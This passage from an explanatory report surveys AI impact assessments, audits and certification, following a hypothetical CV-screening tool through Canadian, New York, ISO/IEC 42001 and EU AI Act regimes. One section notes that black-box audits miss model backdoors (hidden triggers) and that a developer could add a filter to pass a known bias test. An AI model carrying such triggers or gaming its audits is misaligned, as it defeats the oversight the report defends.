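| HUDERIA | Nobody, unless a government adopts it | Throughout the system's life | No general duty | Data and design count as context; workers could count as people whose rights are at risk |
| US memorandum | Federal agencies | Before deployment, with updates | A list of AI uses, but not necessarily the assessments | Data quality |

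None of these requires an assessor to find out how much electricity was used to train a model or what its data workers earned. Planners may consider energy use in an environmental assessment of a data centre, and some researchers have proposed a separate sustainability impact assessment for AI, but a department that buys a hiring tool would not normally see either assessment.

### What assessments have done in practice

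There is some evidence that filling in an impact assessment form changes how people think about AI risks. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 students took on roles such as product manager and completed one of three templates (Canada's, a US federal one or Microsoft's) for an imagined generative AI system. The exercise changed some students' views of the risks and of experts' responsibility for them. The students also doubted that the forms would do much to foresee or prevent harm. The study is weak evidence about what a company would do with the same form, because the classroom exercise had no launch date or sales target.

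Real assessments have turned up more mundane problems. Dutch public bodies applied a fundamental rights assessment to 15 of their algorithms in 2023 and 2024, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities, Utrecht University, which helped to run the pilot. The pilot report, published by the Government of the Netherlands (2024), recommends coordinating the work when several municipalities use the same algorithm and clarifying how the assessment relates to the others that officials must complete. If 50 municipalities bought the hiring tool, its maker could receive 50 versions of the same question about its training data, and a small municipality would have little power to insist on an answer.

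Canada's publication rule lets outsiders compare an official forecast with the experience of the people affected. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, did this for a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. They read the immigration department's published assessment and an official peer review of it alongside Reddit discussions among applicants. The official documents emphasise transparency and safeguards, but the applicants could not tell how officials reached decisions and compared cases with one another to work it out. They also described waiting and uncertainty as harms in themselves, which the assessment did not adequately capture. Reddit users are not a representative sample of visa applicants, and they could not know which delays the sorting system had caused. Even so, an assessment that rates the effects of a decision is likely to miss the harm done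 by months of waiting beforehand.

How much a publication rule reveals also depends on what officials choose to write down. In November 2025 Canada released a register of its federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. The entries described technical functions well enough, but mostly left out how much discretion staff had, what training they needed and how they dealt with uncertain results. A reader of such an entry for the hiring tool would learn that it scores CVs, but not whether recruiters ever overrule the scores.

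Facebook's assessment in Myanmar had a more serious gap. In 2018 the company hired BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effects on human rights there. Beginning in August 2017, soldiers had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, and people had used Facebook to spread hatred against them. BSR concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook published the report. In *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal (2021) treat the assessment as a failure that others can learn from. They argue that the assessors paid too little attention to the platform's algorithms, including those that decided which posts people saw.

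The remedies assessors consider depend on how they describe the system. If they describe Facebook only as a place where people post, the harm comes from bad posts and the obvious remedy is more moderators who read Burmese. Changing the ranking becomes a possible remedy too if they also describe how Facebook chooses which posts to promote. The assessment also came after the worst violence, so it could help Facebook act differently later but could not forecast the harm to people who had already fled.

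### Impacts and harms

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation for such gaps. They argue from the history of impact assessment in other fields that an "impact" is partly a product of the assessment. People suffer harms whether or not anyone assesses them, but a harm becomes an impact only when assessors, regulators and the organisation settle on how to define and record it and who has to respond. Those with more power over the process therefore have more say over what counts. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues warn that organisations will settle on measures that are easy to manage but too far from what people actually experience.

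In the hiring example, the employer can record the average difference in scores between two groups of names, but an applicant experiences six months of rejections without learning why. The score gap is a reasonable proxy for part of that experience, and the employer can act on it. But once the gap becomes the official measure of impact, the employer can bring it below one point and report success while many applicants are no better off. *Assembling Accountability*, from the American research institute Data & Society, lists "impact" and "harms and redress" as separate components of an assessment, which at least makes them harder to confuse.

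The argument allows that impacts are real and that some definitions are better than others, since a measure can be closer to a harm or further from it. Metcalf and colleagues want assessors to bring it as close as they can. The usual reply to their argument is that public participation can correct the definitions, but this is partly their own proposal, since they also want affected communities to take part.

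San José, California, ran a pilot in which companies used street images to train software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles in which people lived. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes work with the city's digital privacy office on a process for community organisations to respond to the pilot and help shape its scope. An engineer might define the impact as the share of tents the software misses, while someone who lives in a van may be more worried about being detected. Data & Society has since used 18 months of such trials to produce a toolkit that developers, deployers and community groups can use to find the people affected and make changes in response to their concerns.

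Participation helps only if organisers invite the right people and someone is required to act on what they say. The Canadian secretariat got a point for consulting external stakeholders about Knockri, but it listed only academia and international organisations, not job candidates. People harmed during development are harder to reach. A department in Ottawa can invite job applicants to a meeting fairly easily, but it probably does not know which firm employed the model company's data workers, or in which country.

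### The "Impact Matters!" method

Züger and colleagues include questions about development in the assessment itself. They worked with Greenpeace and ECOnGOOD, an organisation that assesses companies' contribution to the public interest, and designed their method mainly for projects that claim to use AI for good. They call it an audit because outsiders assess a system already in use. It begins with documents and expert briefings, then moves to at least four interviews, two with the project's organisational lead and two with its technical lead. The interviews cover 68 topics and 218 questions. The assessors then rate the project against 32 criteria on a five-step scale from green to red.

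Several questions are not on the Canadian form. The project's leaders explain how they considered working conditions throughout the AI life cycle, who collected the data and whether those people were paid. They describe their hardware, whether they track energy use and emissions, what they know about materials, and what will happen to the system when they retire it. They also say whether they think AI built on extraction and exploitative work could ever serve the public interest, a question that serves more to prompt reflection than to gather evidence.

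The tool maker in the hiring example could answer well about its own office and servers, but it would probably know almost nothing about the model company's data workers. The relevant criterion is whether a project is convincingly committed to good working conditions, both for its own staff and for workers along the life cycle. A tool maker that had asked the model company about pay and received no answer might therefore get a better colour than one that had never asked. That seems fair, but nobody would have learned what the workers earned. Similarly, the energy criterion is whether the project has sufficiently considered its consumption, so a good rating does not require low consumption.

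Züger and colleagues had tested the method on a project at their own institution and completed two of 15 planned audits when they described it. They do not yet report whether any project changed as a result. The method also depends on the project's consent and on what its leaders are willing to disclose, so a company with something to hide can decline to take part.

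## How does an AI audit work, and what can it prove?

An AI audit checks a system or organisation against fixed criteria. Impact assessors mostly have to forecast, but auditors usually have evidence to examine, such as the scores a hiring tool has already given, the model that produced them, or the records of the people who approved it. What an audit can prove depends on which of these the auditor saw. How much to trust its findings also depends on who chose the auditor and who pays them.

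### Outputs, models and procedures

Kim and colleagues, following the researcher Jakob Mökander, distinguish process audits, which cover a provider's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which cover the system's properties and capabilities. Technology-oriented audits differ so much in the access they need that they are worth dividing further, into audits of outputs and audits of the model and its data.

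| Audit of | Access the auditor needs | What it can establish about the hiring tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Permission to submit CVs, or records of past scores | Whether changing the name changes the score, and which groups reach the shortlist | Why scores differ, and how the tool treats kinds of CV that nobody tried |
| Model and data | The model's internal workings, training data and documentation | Whether the tool learned from managers who mostly picked men | Whether recruiters follow the scores |
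| Procedures | Policies, records and interviews with staff | Whether anyone tested the tool before launch, and who could have stopped it | Whether the scores are fair |

A system that scores as fair this year could become unfair after the next update without anyone noticing, which is one reason to audit procedures as well. An audit of procedures could in principle also cover how the model company treats its data workers, much as factory audits cover working conditions, but only if the audit criteria include it.

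### Why outputs alone settle so little

Outside auditors of proprietary systems have often had only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and read the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this with other kinds of access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can train it further to see what changes. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

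An auditor with black-box access might submit 1,000 pairs of CVs to the hiring tool, but the number of possible CVs is practically unlimited, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. If an oddity in the training data makes the tool give full marks to anyone who mentions a particular rowing club, the auditor will find out only if a test CV happens to mention it. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

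The auditor also cannot tell which part of the product produced a result. The tool maker might have added a filter that removes names before the model sees them. Paired CVs that differ only in the name would then get identical scores, even if the model marked down people who went to school in certain neighbourhoods. A tool maker that knew about the test in advance might add the filter to pass it.

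White-box access helps with both problems. The auditor can test the model without the filter and calculate which small changes to a CV would affect the score most, so finding bad cases depends less on luck. An auditor who also had the training data could trace a low score for women back to the warehouse managers' decisions. Determining whether the tool maker obtained those records lawfully would require a separate inquiry.

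There is still a reasonable case for black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. Auditors can easily repeat the queries without understanding how the model works, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Documents alone offer none of these advantages. The two positions are compatible, because an output test can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none. For example, a single pair of CVs with a 40-point gap shows that the tool treated two equally qualified people differently. Deeper access matters because most buyers would like an audit to prove that the system has no faults.

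What an auditor can measure also depends on which records come with the model. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) describes seven levels of access, from process documents up to the full model. At one intermediate level, the auditor has the real inputs but no record of results to compare the predictions with. That auditor could compare the hiring tool's scores across groups, but could not tell whether high scorers did the job better than low scorers. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know what access an auditor had before they can interpret the findings.

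### The stages of an internal audit

Employees can usually get the access that outsiders lack. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, propose an internal audit that a dedicated team carries out before launch. Most of them worked at Google. They divide it into five stages, each with its own documents:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for, which principles the company has committed itself to and whom the product could affect. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, and barely touch the system.
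2. **Mapping.** They record who built which part and interview those people. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a design could go wrong and what would follow.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the development records. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes how someone collected the data. If a record is missing, they can make the product team write it.
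4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious possibilities on the list, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles, agree repairs with the engineers and write a report that managers can use to decide whether to launch.

Raji and colleagues describe audits of two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Its datasheet shows that about 78 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, and the auditors note that the booth may also fail people who smile differently, such as some autistic people. The company can retrain the model or leave the feature off unless a customer turns it on. The other product screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may lead to a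 child's death. For this product, the auditors might recommend delaying or cancelling the project.

The main weakness of an internal audit is that the auditors work for the company they are examining. They also judge it against its own principles, which Raji and colleagues admit are often vague. Raji and colleagues warn that such audits could become reputation management, and they regard internal audit as one check among several. The procedure doesn't require the company to publish the report. Internal auditors therefore tend to see more than outsiders do, but the public has less reason to believe them.

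### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 takes nearly the opposite approach. It requires an outside auditor, a public result and a narrow test of outputs, in which the auditor compares a tool's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received certain notices. The city passed the law in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023.

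Suppose the supermarket opens stores in New York, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The tool shortlists 220 men and 180 women, so the selection rate is 22 per cent for men and 18 per cent for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so for women it is 18 ÷ 22, or 0.82.

Americans usually judge such a ratio by the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidance on employment discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 raises a presumption that the employer's method may be having a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages the group whether or not anyone intends it to. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to Local Law 144, describes the rule as a convention that prompts further investigation but does not settle a case. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the supermarket could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep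 using the tool without breaking that law.

If three of the women's places had gone to men, the ratio would have been 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. Still, the ratio is fairly informative for groups of this size, because if the tool picked 400 of these 2,000 people at random, the lower of the two rates would fall below four-fifths of the higher only about 1 per cent of the time.

With small groups, chance can easily produce an alarming ratio. Suppose ten of the applicants are Native American, and the tool shortlists 20 per cent of everyone else. An even-handed tool would give each of the ten a 20 per cent chance and shortlist two of them on average. If it shortlists one, their ratio is 0.5, and if it shortlists three, they become the most selected group and everyone else has a ratio of 0.67. The even-handed tool would shortlist one or none of the ten about 38 per cent of the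 time.

The city therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, here fewer than 40 people. This is statistically sound, but members of the smallest groups learn nothing from the audit. *Null Compliance* found that employers omitted 20 per cent of the impact ratios in the published audits it reviewed because the groups were too small, and most of the omissions concerned indigenous groups.

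Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same tool, which makes the groups larger but may hide a problem at one employer. For example, ten employers might each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Nine shortlist 200 of each sex, while the tenth, the supermarket, shortlists 240 men and 160 women, a ratio of 0.67. The pooled ratio is 1,960 women to 2,040 men, or 0.96.

The city's rule can also miss disparities in tools that give scores, because it compares groups by their scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median. If 520 men and 480 women do so, the ratio is 0.92. But the supermarket's recruiters read only the top fifth, and if men's scores are more spread out than women's, that fifth could easily contain 240 men and 160 women. The official ratio would still be 0.92, while the ratio at the recruiters' cutoff would be 0.67.

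### A good ratio and a bad tool

An impact ratio compares success rates between groups, but it does not measure whether a tool's scores predict who can do the job. A tool that scored CVs at random would be useless for hiring, yet its impact ratio would be close to 1 in any large sample. To show that a tool is valid, an auditor needs different evidence, such as how well high and low scorers later performed at work. Employers rarely have that evidence for the people they turned away.

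Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, thinks validity should come first. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the question for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is whether it measures what the job requires. A low ratio may therefore be lawful. In the earlier forklift example, the tool shortlisted 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.33, but an employer that really needed licensed drivers would have a good defence.

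A tool with a good impact ratio can also be unlawful. New York's audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject every applicant over 55 and still do well. In 2023 the EEOC settled a claim against an employer whose system automatically screened out older applicants. A tool maker could also improve a poor ratio by adding five points to every woman's score, but since 1991 federal law has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores by sex or race.

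### How the law fared

For *Null Compliance*, researchers had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on two job sites, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about warehouse or supermarket jobs.

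An employer with no public audit may still be complying with the law, so the 95 per cent figure is not a rate of violation. The employer may not use an automated tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or may have posted the audit where a determined student could not find it in half an hour. It may also have broken the law, for instance by using a covered tool without knowing that the law existed, or by paying for an audit and then keeping it private. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers call this "null compliance", because they could count the employers that visibly complied but could not calculate how many had broken the law.

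Much of the uncertainty comes from the law's scope. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The supermarket reads only the top fifth of applications, so its tool is probably covered. A rival that used the same tool but gave its score the same weight as work experience could reasonably decide that its use was not covered. An audit would then protect someone who applied to both firms at only one of them, depending on how each describes its internal process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

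In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and chose not to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios under 0.8 in two areas before the students began their search. Employers have a reason to publish only flattering results, though this evidence doesn't prove that they do. A low ratio could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year.

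The results were similar a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and rechecked the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was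 told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt's consultancy sells audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement, but the two articles agree on the main findings.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. More than one of these may belong to the same company. The comparison is still damaging, because these employers had already published audits. It does not cover the much larger number that had published none.

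The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and too few resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It declined to investigate why so few people complain, to look for violations on its own initiative, or to fully pursue the potential violations the Comptroller had found. *Null Compliance* had said the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

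Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, since early 2026, along with more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to the law firm's clients published on 17 November, names algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated employment tools. A more active department would help, but the law would still be narrow. In September the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* judged that the law's scope had apparently been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

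### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or in the result. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad impact ratios may not get next year's contract. Definitions of independence differ on whether this arrangement qualifies. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a joint paper by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reserves "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation they examine. By that standard, most New York bias audits are second-party.

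The best evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid matters comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random for a new system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

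Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. More honest reporting would have done little for the people breathing the air if the plants had ignored it.

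New York could copy most of this by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a levy on employers and having a second auditor recalculate a random tenth of the results. Some of the effect might not carry over, because Gujarat's plants faced a legal limit and a regulator that could punish them for exceeding it, while New York's employers face no minimum ratio. A second AI auditor would also depend on the same employer records as the first, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney again. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together and could not say how much each one contributed, so a city that adopted only the random assignment might get much less of the effect.

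### Training, codes and access rights

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well about whether it should become a profession like medicine or accountancy. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurer needs technical and legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. The argument for training and certification is that buyers and regulators cannot easily judge an auditor's work. The head of recruitment at the supermarket cannot quickly tell that an auditor used the median when the shortlist depended on the top fifth. A qualification would at least show that the auditor had learned the difference. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, since someone who audits credit scoring may know little about social media. They also want a shared professional culture alongside the formal rules.

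The interviewees disagreed about how to apply these skills and who should award the certificates. Some warned that certification might not make auditors' methods more consistent or effective, and that technical standards can narrow what an auditor looks at. Training also doesn't change incentives, which were the problem in Gujarat, where the auditors already knew how to measure pollution. Groves and colleagues suggest that, where regulation is weak, standards and training should show how assurance supports clients' business priorities as well as accountability. That may well sell more audits, but an auditor who sells them as a way to increase revenue will find it harder to deliver one that stops a sale. A code of ethics could help if a professional body can expel members who break it, as it can in medicine and law.

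Even competent, independent auditors need access to the system they are auditing. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, because the city has no power over software developers based elsewhere. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the developer's system or training data. A right of access would therefore have to bind the tool maker, and perhaps the company that supplies the underlying model. Developers object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their tests through an interface that prevents them from copying the model, or work in a secure room at the developer's premises, under legal duties like those that auditors in other industries already accept. Such arrangements matter even more for the developers of the most powerful models, but may seem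 excessive for a CV-screening tool, and the cost would fall hardest on small tool makers. Still, an employer is unlikely to learn from the scores alone why its tool marks women down, or whether the next version will do the same.

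## What does an AI certificate certify?

An audit report on the hiring tool might contain forty pages of ratios and caveats, and the supermarket's head of recruitment may read none of them. A certificate reduces all this to a yes. That is convenient, but people can easily mistake what was certified, which is often the company that made the tool rather than the tool itself.

### Standards, certifiers and accreditors

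ISO and IEC write standards but do not certify anyone. A certification body, usually a private firm, checks the tool maker against the standard for a fee. A national accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* that Aprio, an American accounting firm, gained this accreditation in July 2026. In many markets a firm can sell certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditor's name as well as the certifier's.

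What the yes means depends on whether the certifier examined a product, a management system or a person.

| Certificate for | What the assessor examines | What the supermarket can conclude | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | One version of the hiring tool | That version met the criteria in the test | The tool maker retrains the model a month later |
| A management system | How the tool maker sets policy, assesses risks and corrects faults | The company has a working procedure for handling problems | The procedure tolerates a large gap in scores |
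| A person | What an engineer or auditor knows | Someone at the company has studied bias testing | A manager ignores that person's advice |

Product certificates work well for kettles because other kettles of the same model will behave much like the one tested. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems* that certification is the most popular way of verifying software, but does not transfer directly to systems whose behaviour depends on machine learning. A hiring tool's behaviour, for example, can change whenever its maker retrains it.

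Certificates for people have a similar problem, because knowledge goes out of date. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) reviewed seven schemes and proposals and rated certificates for individuals lowest of the four types they compared. This was partly because methods for testing fairness and safety change quickly and partly because an exam cannot easily test moral character. One of the schemes was a Finnish online course that gives a certificate to anyone who completes 90 per cent of the exercises and scores at least half marks on those attempted. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and the courses they reviewed were not for professional auditors. But outdated knowledge is also a problem for the British plan to begin by certifying assurance professionals, unless they have to renew their certificates.

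### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. The tool maker would begin with a scope statement, which defines the activities and parts of the company that the system covers. The scope might be the development and support of recruitment software at its Leeds office. This would exclude a chatbot that its Dublin office sells and the entire model company, which the tool maker does not control. The certificate states the scope, which a buyer should read first.

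The tool maker then assesses risks and impacts. Its risk assessment can include anything that threatens its own objectives for AI, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a customer. Its impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, including the applicants, and for groups and societies. The tool maker decides how to rate these consequences and how much risk it will accept.

The tool maker then compares its controls, the measures that keep the risks down, with a list of 38 in an annex to the standard. The list covers subjects such as the origin of data, testing, information for users and relations with suppliers. In a statement of applicability, the tool maker records which of the listed controls it uses and gives reasons for leaving out the others. It does not have to publish this statement, but a customer can ask for it.

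Once the company has run the system for a while, audited itself and discussed the results with senior managers, the certification body audits it in two stages. In the first, the auditors mainly read documents to see whether the company is ready. In the second, they check whether staff do what the documents describe. For example, they might trace a complaint from the support desk to the engineer who investigated it. If they find a major failure, such as a missing impact assessment for the main product, the company has to correct it before receiving the certificate.

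A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, in which they check part of the system, and they do a fuller audit before renewal. The maker could release a dozen versions of its tool between visits.

Certifiers have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since July 2025. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and expects accreditation bodies to use it when they assess certifiers. In *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), BSI, the British standards body, links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of this market. An auditor with twenty years' experience of factory quality manuals may not know what to ask about training data. The ISO table of contents also has headings for conflicts of interest, complaints, and the suspension or withdrawal of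 certificates.

One annex deals with how long an audit should take, which matters commercially because a certifier that spends four days can charge less than one that spends eight. In ISO's final draft, the concepts listed in that annex include the number of people "under the organization's control" who are involved in AI life cycle processes. Data workers employed by a contractor abroad might not count, depending on how the certifier interprets "control". A company that outsourced its data work could then get a shorter audit than one that employed the same workers itself.

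### A certified company with a discriminatory tool

ISO/IEC 42001 does not limit how unfair a tool may be. Suppose a company's policy is to release a version of its CV-scoring tool only if average scores for otherwise identical CVs with white British and South Asian names differ by less than five points. The latest version scores the CVs with white British names four points higher on average. The engineers ran the test, a manager signed off the result and the company filed it for review, so the auditors find that the management system works as described.

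Suppose also that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the supermarket's cutoff lets through 20 per cent of applicants with white British names. It then lets through only about 13 per cent of equally qualified applicants with South Asian names. The impact ratio is 0.67, well below four-fifths, so the supermarket could lose a discrimination case while the tool maker kept its certificate.

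The auditors could object if the company had no reason for choosing five points or had ignored discrimination law, but the standard gives them no number to use instead. Cihon and colleagues call this failure means-ends decoupling, in which the holder meets the criteria but the criteria do not achieve their purpose. Stricter auditing would not fix it, but would help with symbol-substance decoupling, their term for cases where the holder does not meet the criteria, for example because the tool maker wrote a testing policy and never ran the tests.

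The certificate still gives the supermarket some useful information. If its recruiters discover the gap, the supplier will have someone responsible for the problem, records that may explain it and a procedure for correcting it. A supplier without these might not know which version it had sold. But to find out whether the tool is fair, the supermarket needs results from testing it.

### Links to environmental and safety standards

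ISO's management standards, which include ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, ISO 14001 for the environment and ISO 45001 for health and safety at work, share a structure so that organisations can use them together. Thomas and colleagues suggest that organisations could start with the AI standard and go on to adopt the others, which could help them act ethically throughout the supply chain. They want governments to encourage certification in their AI regulations for this reason.

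This could work fairly well for a company that owns most of its operations. A model company with its own data centres might record in its AI impact assessment how much water a training run will need. Its environmental managers could then set a target, and one team of auditors could check both systems. There is some evidence that the environmental standard, ISO 14001, makes a difference. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which certified companies were more likely to have environmental management practices, and companies with those practices performed better. These are correlations, though, and cleaner companies may be more willing to apply.

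The hope is much weaker for the tool maker. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require it to hold the other two certificates, and each certificate has its own scope. The tool maker could hold all three for its Leeds office, where the main hazards are poor seating and an old boiler, while other companies ran the data centre, employed the data workers and owned the mine. The AI standard has controls on suppliers, and its guidance on impact assessment mentions environmental sustainability, which would give the tool maker a reason to ask the model company for figures. If the model company refused, the tool maker could record the refusal and carry on. Even if the model company provided good figures, its emissions would not have to stay below any limit, because ISO 14001 requires a company to manage and improve its environmental performance but sets no maximum for emissions.

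Combining the standards could at least expose trade-offs. Cihon and colleagues warn that a narrow criterion can improve one thing and worsen another. For example, an AI system may need more computing power, and so more energy, to meet a performance standard. A company that looked at its AI and environmental systems together might notice this trade-off. But it would have to pay for several certificates, and Thomas and colleagues already worry that small firms and non-profits cannot afford even one.

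### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's conformity assessment covers the product. From December 2027, the tool maker will have to show that its tool meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security before selling it in the EU. Who checks this depends on the type of system.

| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
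| Tools for hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and most other listed uses | The maker |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, whose maker has fully applied harmonised standards | The maker or an outside body, as the maker chooses |
| Other high-risk biometric systems | An outside body |
| AI that is a safety component of a product with its own EU safety law, such as a lift | Generally whoever that law requires, which may be an outside body |

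The tool maker verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements for the tool, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool in an EU database and applies the CE mark, which can be digital for software. The mark can appear on a tool that nobody outside the company has examined, though a recruiter who sees it could easily suppose that an official has tested the tool. When an outside body is involved in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

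The Act calls such an outside body a notified body. It reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can examine the training and test data. If everything else is insufficient, it can ask for access to the model itself. An auditor with that access could look for the cause of the four-point gap as well as for a record that someone had measured it.

Cihon and colleagues explain that the European Commission's 2020 White Paper proposed mandatory third-party assessment for high-risk AI, but the existing notified bodies lacked the necessary expertise and capacity. Letting most makers check themselves avoids this bottleneck but makes the checks less independent. Cihon and colleagues rated self-certification poorly for accuracy because of the conflict of interest, though they thought strong enforcement after a harm could partly make up for it. The Act allows fines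 of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of a provider's duties. This should deter the tool maker from signing a false declaration if it thinks a regulator is likely to check.

Harmonised standards are meant to make the Act's requirements precise enough to test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, a maker that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and these delays were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. In October 2025 they released a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, for public comment and announced measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not carry this presumption.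 That standard was not written for the Act, and it lets a company set its own objectives, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people.

### A certificate for AI agents

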